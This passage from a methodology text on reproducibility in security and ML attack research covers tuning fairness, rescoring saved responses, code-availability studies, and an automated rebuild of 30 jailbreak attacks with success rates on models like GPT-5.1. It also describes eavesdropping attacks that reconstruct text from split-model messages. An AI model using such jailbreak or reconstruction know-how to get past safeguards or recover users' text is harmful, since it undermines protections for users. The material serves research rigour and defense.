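A paper that compared the tuned attack with the untuned baseline would report a lead of 9.2 points. The lead is 5.9 points with both at their defaults and 2.7 with both tuned. If the two attacks' outcomes on the same image have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the 2.7-point lead is about one point, so the choice of test images probably doesn't explain it. Other seeds or targets might still change that lead.

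The new attack's success rate falls by 4.3 points from validation to test, and the baseline's by 1.5. With 200 validation images, σ is about 3.4 points, so choosing the best of 20 trials could account for both falls, because the best score is likely to be partly luck. The six earlier designs gave the new attack more chances to score well on the validation images by luck, and a report that counted only the 20 trials would omit them.

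Although the number of trials was equal, the search was not equally thorough, because the team tried only a quarter of the new attack's combinations. The attack's best result may therefore be higher than 64.2%. If the team had tuned on the target instead of its own model, the new attack would have used another 1,100 calls for each of the 1,000 test images, for a total of 1,600 per image instead of the advertised 500.

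## Code, logs and independent reruns

A tuning report or a list of seeds is a claim about what somebody ran. Another team can check that claim only as far as the records it receives from those runs allow.

| Check | What the other team needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the scores | The outcome of every run on every test example | Arithmetic errors, and averages that depend on a few runs |
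| Rescore the answers | The raw responses and the rule for success | Errors by the judge |
| Rerun the attack | Code, software versions, split files, the target's weights and the seeds | Unreported settings and lucky runs |
| Retrain the target | The training code and data as well | A target that was unusually easy or hard to attack |
| Rebuild the attack | Only the paper | Steps that the paper left out |

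*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* recommends releasing the exact version of every software package and either the split itself or a script that regenerates it. It also advises keeping the code behind a paper's figures separate from any general-purpose library, which makes sense because a library keeps changing after publication.

Each run, including a failed one, should leave one record with its settings, seed, software versions and output for every example.

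### Why raw responses matter

Suppose a judge gave an attack a success rate of *s*. A new judge confirms a share *c* of the responses that the old judge flagged, and flags a share *d* of those that the old judge passed. Then

new rate = *c* · *s* + *d* · (1 − *s*)

A summary table contains *s* but neither *c* nor *d*. Suppose attack A scored 60% and attack B 50%. If the new judge confirms half of A's successes and 80% of B's, and flags 5% of the other responses for both, A drops to 32% and B to 42.5%. A team can find these new scores by running the new judge on the saved responses, without querying the target. If it has only the table, it has to run both attacks again, perhaps on a model that its owner has since changed or withdrawn.

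If an attack used a judge during its search, researchers should save every response, not just the final one for each request, so that the results can be rescored with a new judge. When an attack stops at the first response its judge flags, a new judge might flag an earlier one. The new judge might also not flag the last response, in which case the attack would have continued. Rescoring the saved responses may therefore give a different result from rerunning the search with the new judge.

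### Capture and replay

Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, save everything the attacker observes as well as the attack's output. Their main experiments concern language models split between a user's computer and a server. The user's computer runs the first layers and sends the server intermediate numbers instead of text. During training, the server sends gradients back. An eavesdropper tries to reconstruct the text from these messages. The procedure has four steps:

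1. Run the target on the test documents and save the messages in both directions.
2. Give each attack only the messages that its assumed attacker could see.
3. Save the text that each attack reconstructs.
4. Compare it with the original text in a separate program.

All the attacks use the same target and messages, so their results are paired. Researchers can add a new attack to the comparison later without retraining the target.

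In one experiment on GPT-2, an attacker who saw only the user's messages recovered 94.20% of the tokens, and one who also saw the gradients recovered 97.38%. The share of 32-token documents recovered without any error rose much more, from 13.71% to 37.77%. The token rates alone aren't enough to calculate those shares. If errors were independent and equally likely at every token, the shares would be 0.942<sup>32</sup>, or 14.8%, and 0.9738<sup>32</sup>, or 42.8%. With the saved reconstructions, anyone can count complete documents, recovered names, or anything else that turns out to matter.

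Politis and Pappas distinguish rescoring saved predictions from regenerating them. Regenerating them also tests the attack's code, but neither method would reveal a mistake in the original recording. Replaying a recording works only for passive attacks. An attack that chooses each query based on the previous answer needs a live target, because the recording contains answers only to the queries originally sent.

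The suite can also chain its log entries with hashes, so that checking the log against a retained copy of the hashes reveals later edits or deletions. But Politis and Pappas acknowledge that a dishonest team could change the log and recompute the whole chain.

### How often released code works

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, examined 744 machine-learning papers published at the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They found code for 298 of them and tried to run all of it.

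| Outcome | Papers | Share of all 744 papers | Share of the 298 with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code available | 298 | 40% | 100% |
| Did not run | 166 | 22% | 56% |
| Ran and gave the published results | 59 | 8% | 20% |
| Ran and gave different results | 11 | 1% | 4% |
| Ran, but lacked parameters, files or outputs | 66 | 9% | 22% |

The last four rows add up to 302 because the counts for each conference exceed its total by one. This probably explains why sources give different percentages. Subtracting the 166 failures from the 298 repositories leaves 132 that ran, or 44%. Adding the three groups that ran gives 136, or 46%, the figure Heye and colleagues quote. The 2023 paper also gives 42% in one place, apparently because it uses the last row's 22% for the last two rows together. About 18% of all the papers had code that ran.

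The team spent at most an hour getting each repository to work and trained models for at most ten hours, so some of the failures might have run with more time. On the other hand, the team counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published one. The most common obstacle was that repositories didn't list the package versions they needed, or needed versions that no longer installed. One program finished without producing any results to compare with the paper. Only 22% of the repositories specified a fixed split between training and test data, and only 17% included a trained model.

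A follow-up paper, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), covered 2,009 papers on all security topics from four other conferences. Of these, 579 (29%) had code or data. About 10% of all the papers had something that ran, and 3.9% had something that reproduced the results. The team also found 56 broken links, more than half to repositories from the previous four years.

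The latest papers in these studies are from 2022 and 2023. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) collected 1,388 sets of released research code from the top four conferences for 2023 to 2025, but this count doesn't show how much of the code runs. *ReproBridge* (2026) found that 70.3% of 1,463 results from 36 papers at ICML 2026, a general machine-learning conference, were numerically compatible with the published ones. The sample was favourable, because all 36 papers had released code and 14 others dropped out over missing material, heavy computing needs or closed models. The check also covered only each paper's own method, although a benchmark comparison depends just as much on the baselines.

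### Code that runs and proves little

In August 2026, Chen's *From Runnable to Verifiable* audited 104 papers in which language models or agents reproduce and test known software vulnerabilities. Other researchers could access the code or data of 59 (57%). Two anonymous repositories, set up for peer review, expired between Chen's first check and the download.

Chen then ran the code for a sample of 18 of the 59 papers. For ten, the declared workflow finished with the code as released, and for one more it finished after a small repair to the software environment. With only 18 papers, the 95% interval for the share that finished as released runs from about 34% to 75%.

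A benchmark from one of these papers contains 102 cases, each presented as reproducing a particular vulnerability. In 58 cases, the vulnerability named in the script differed from the one named on its folder. Chen also reran cases on patched software, where the vulnerability no longer exists. The benchmark's script or log still signalled success in 20 of the 30 cases with a clear outcome. Some scripts forced a crash that would happen in any version.

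Those cases come from a single benchmark and were not a random sample, so the failure rate may not hold elsewhere. But the method is useful beyond that benchmark. Researchers should test success checks, including jailbreak judges and watermark detectors, on cases where success is impossible.

### Rebuilding thirty jailbreaks

Rebuilding a method from its description tests whether the paper is complete. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff tried this for 255 papers without using the authors' code. Olszewski and colleagues (2023) report that he succeeded with 62% of them.

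Language models can now do much of the work of rebuilding published attacks. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used them to rebuild 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. One model turned each attack's paper into a plan, a second wrote the code, and a third compared the code with the plan line by line and sent back corrections. For 22 of the attacks, the models could also read the original code.

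To check fidelity, the researchers ran each rebuilt attack in one setting from its original paper, with the same requests and target and, where feasible, the same judge. The rebuilt attacks' success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but this understates the mismatch because positive and negative gaps cancel. Individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points, and six of the 30 exceeded 10 points. The researchers report an average absolute gap of 5.7 points, but the success rates in their results table give 5.9 because three of the printed differences are wrong.

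The repair procedure was also one-sided. When a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below its published score, another agent looked for the cause and patched the code, but attacks that scored too high were not rechecked this way. The extra step narrowed the average gap for six attacks from −16.2 to −7.6 points. This raised the average across all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points, from what would otherwise have been about −1.5. Because the published scores guided the repairs, agreement with them is weak evidence that they were right.

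When models rebuilt five attacks from the papers alone, the average success rate was 66.5%, and it rose to 86.3% when they could also read the original code. The published average was 77.0%, so the rebuilt attacks were 10.5 points below it without the code and 9.3 points above it with the code. The code evidently specifies details that the papers leave open, though Fang and colleagues picked these five attacks partly for their large gains.

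They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with one set of requests and one judge. Most of the original papers' results in the fidelity check came from versions of GPT-4, where published success rates ranged from 42% to 100%. On GPT-5.1, the same attacks averaged 29.5%, with six at 0% and one at 94%. One attack's success rate ranged from 0% on one model to 100% on another. Which type of attack worked better also depended on the target. On GPT-4, attacks that adapt to the target's replies averaged 71.5%, against 45.0% for those that sample many candidates. On GPT-5.1, the adaptive attacks averaged 26.8% and the sampling attacks averaged 50.9%.

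This common test used the same requests, targets and judges for every attack, but it ran each attack with the settings from its own paper. Attacks that make more attempts therefore kept that advantage.

### A released agent without its training record

CAGE Challenge 4 is a simulated company network on which researchers compare learned defenders against a scripted attacker. The score is the average reward per episode, which is negative, so closer to zero is better. Two defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, became the standard baselines because their developers released code and trained models. KEEP had finished fifth of 14 in the challenge, but nobody could run the four entries ranked above it.

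*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) reports a November 2026 rerun of the released KEEP model that scored −191.3, close to the published −193.7. But nobody can repeat a training run exactly, because the released training program never seeds the processes that run the episodes. The program also builds a slightly smaller network than the released model's, and the repository doesn't record how long that model trained or how its developers selected it.

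The auditors repaired the seeding, matched the released network and trained KEEP from scratch with three seeds. They stopped each run at the point where, according to a comment in the code, the policy no longer improves. The three runs scored −316.7, −218.7 and −190.0. The released score is therefore attainable, but a single released model is weak evidence of what the training method usually produces. Two of the runs were still improving when training stopped, so differences in learning speed may explain part of the spread.

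The challenge's evaluation script seeds the network but not the defender's random choices. Two evaluations of the same KEEP model on the same 100 episodes differed by up to 14.9 points, while only 4.65 points separate the top two entries on the leaderboard.

The script's log also records too little for rescoring. It includes actions and total rewards, but not the reward at each step or which machines the attacker had actually taken over. Using their own recorder, Rice and colleagues found that every order to restore a machine loses the team one point, a penalty missing from the documentation's reward tables. This penalty accounts for 40.3 of the 50.9 points between the two baselines. The recorder also let them check KEEP's restorations against both the true state of the network, by which 45.6% were correct, and the alerts KEEP had received, by which 71.6% were. Another paper reports a precision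 of 61% for KEEP without defining a correct recovery.

The audit checked five published sets of results for four facts: the model and code used, the seeds and how much scores varied, the score in each scenario, and the attacker used. None includes all four. One compares a team of seven defending agents with teams of five.

### What artifact review certifies

Many conferences ask volunteers to examine the code and data, or "artifacts", behind accepted papers. ACM has separate badges for artifacts that are publicly available, for artifacts that are documented and run, and for results that another team has reproduced. The second badge shows that the code can produce results, but Keita and Homan (2026) point out in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that it doesn't show that the code produced the numbers in the paper. No badge certifies that the comparison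 was fair. Taking part is usually voluntary and comes after acceptance, so it rarely affects which papers a conference publishes.

In 2022, the USENIX Security conference received 114 artifacts for review. It awarded badges certifying 107 as available, 98 as functional and 65 as reproduced. The 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues followed the instructions for 19 reviewed artifacts and agreed with the badges for 15. Most of the disagreements came from outdated packages or from files that only the review committee could open.

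It is unclear whether review committees make authors more likely to share code or make that code more likely to run. The 2023 study found no significant change in the share of papers with code after 2020, when USENIX introduced its committee (*p* = 0.068). This is weak evidence against committees, because the other three conferences had none in those years. In the 2025 study, reviewed artifacts at ACSAC ran more often than unreviewed ones, but those at WiSec, which also has a committee, did about as well as artifacts at two conferences without one. Authors who volunteer for review may also have had better code before review.

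Artifacts with the highest badge, Results Reproduced, can still be hard for others to build on. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* examined 97 such artifacts, and ISI's *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse* (2026) reports that it found significant room for improvement.

### Results that authors cannot alter later

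Keita and Homan want conferences to require a signed record of every reported experiment. Their tool, K-Veritas, works as follows:

1. The researcher starts the experiment through the tool, by adding a short prefix to the usual command.
2. The tool records what the program prints, hashes the source files and measures the use of the processor and memory.
3. It sends a hash of the whole record to an independent server, which signs it with a key that the researcher never holds.
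4. Anyone can check the signature, which becomes invalid if somebody changes even one digit of the record.

The outside signature fixes the weakness in an unsigned chain of hashes. The tool also counts every run made with it, including failures, which makes it harder to report only the best. But researchers can still do trial runs without the tool, and someone who controls the operating system can feed it false measurements. Keita and Homan acknowledge both limits, but argue that inventing a result now takes only a text editor, while under their system it would take real computation or a serious technical attack.

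A flawed experiment can also receive a valid signature, as the program that chose its best model by test score would have. Honest mistakes of that kind caused most of the misleading results in this field whose cause is known, so signed records would probably help less than published responses and split files.

Another objection is that whoever runs the server could influence which results count as legitimate. Keita and Homan propose several independent servers and say that a paper without a signature could still be accepted. The second point fits poorly with the last phase of their plan, in which conferences would reject unsigned papers without review or flag them for extra scrutiny.

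### Cost, private data and harmful material

Checking other people's work takes a lot of labor and computing. The 2023 study took about eight person-years and more than 10,000 hours of computing. Automation may reduce this. An agent built by Heye and colleagues set up 28% of the artifacts that people had managed to run, and its logs can give reviewers a start on the rest. Saved responses further reduce the labor and computing needed.

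Privacy does prevent some data from being released, but less often than the amount of missing data might suggest. In the 2023 study, 269 papers had not released the data they collected, and about 90% of them gave no reason. Researchers who can't share data can usually still share code, settings and scores for each example. Keita and Homan suggest a minimal record for companies, with final scores, times, software versions and seeds. This would protect trade secrets, but outsiders couldn't use it to rescore anything.

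Jailbreak tests produce working prompts and harmful answers that are risky to publish. Fang and colleagues released their code but acknowledge that rebuilding attacks so quickly could also help people misuse them. One compromise is to publish the scoring code, the verdicts and hashes of the prompt and answer files, but give the files themselves only to approved reviewers. Reviewers can then use the hashes to confirm that they received the files the authors scored. Politis and Pappas similarly make their code public but require a login and manual approval for the data files. It would be better for an independent archive to approve access, because authors have an interest in which critics get it.
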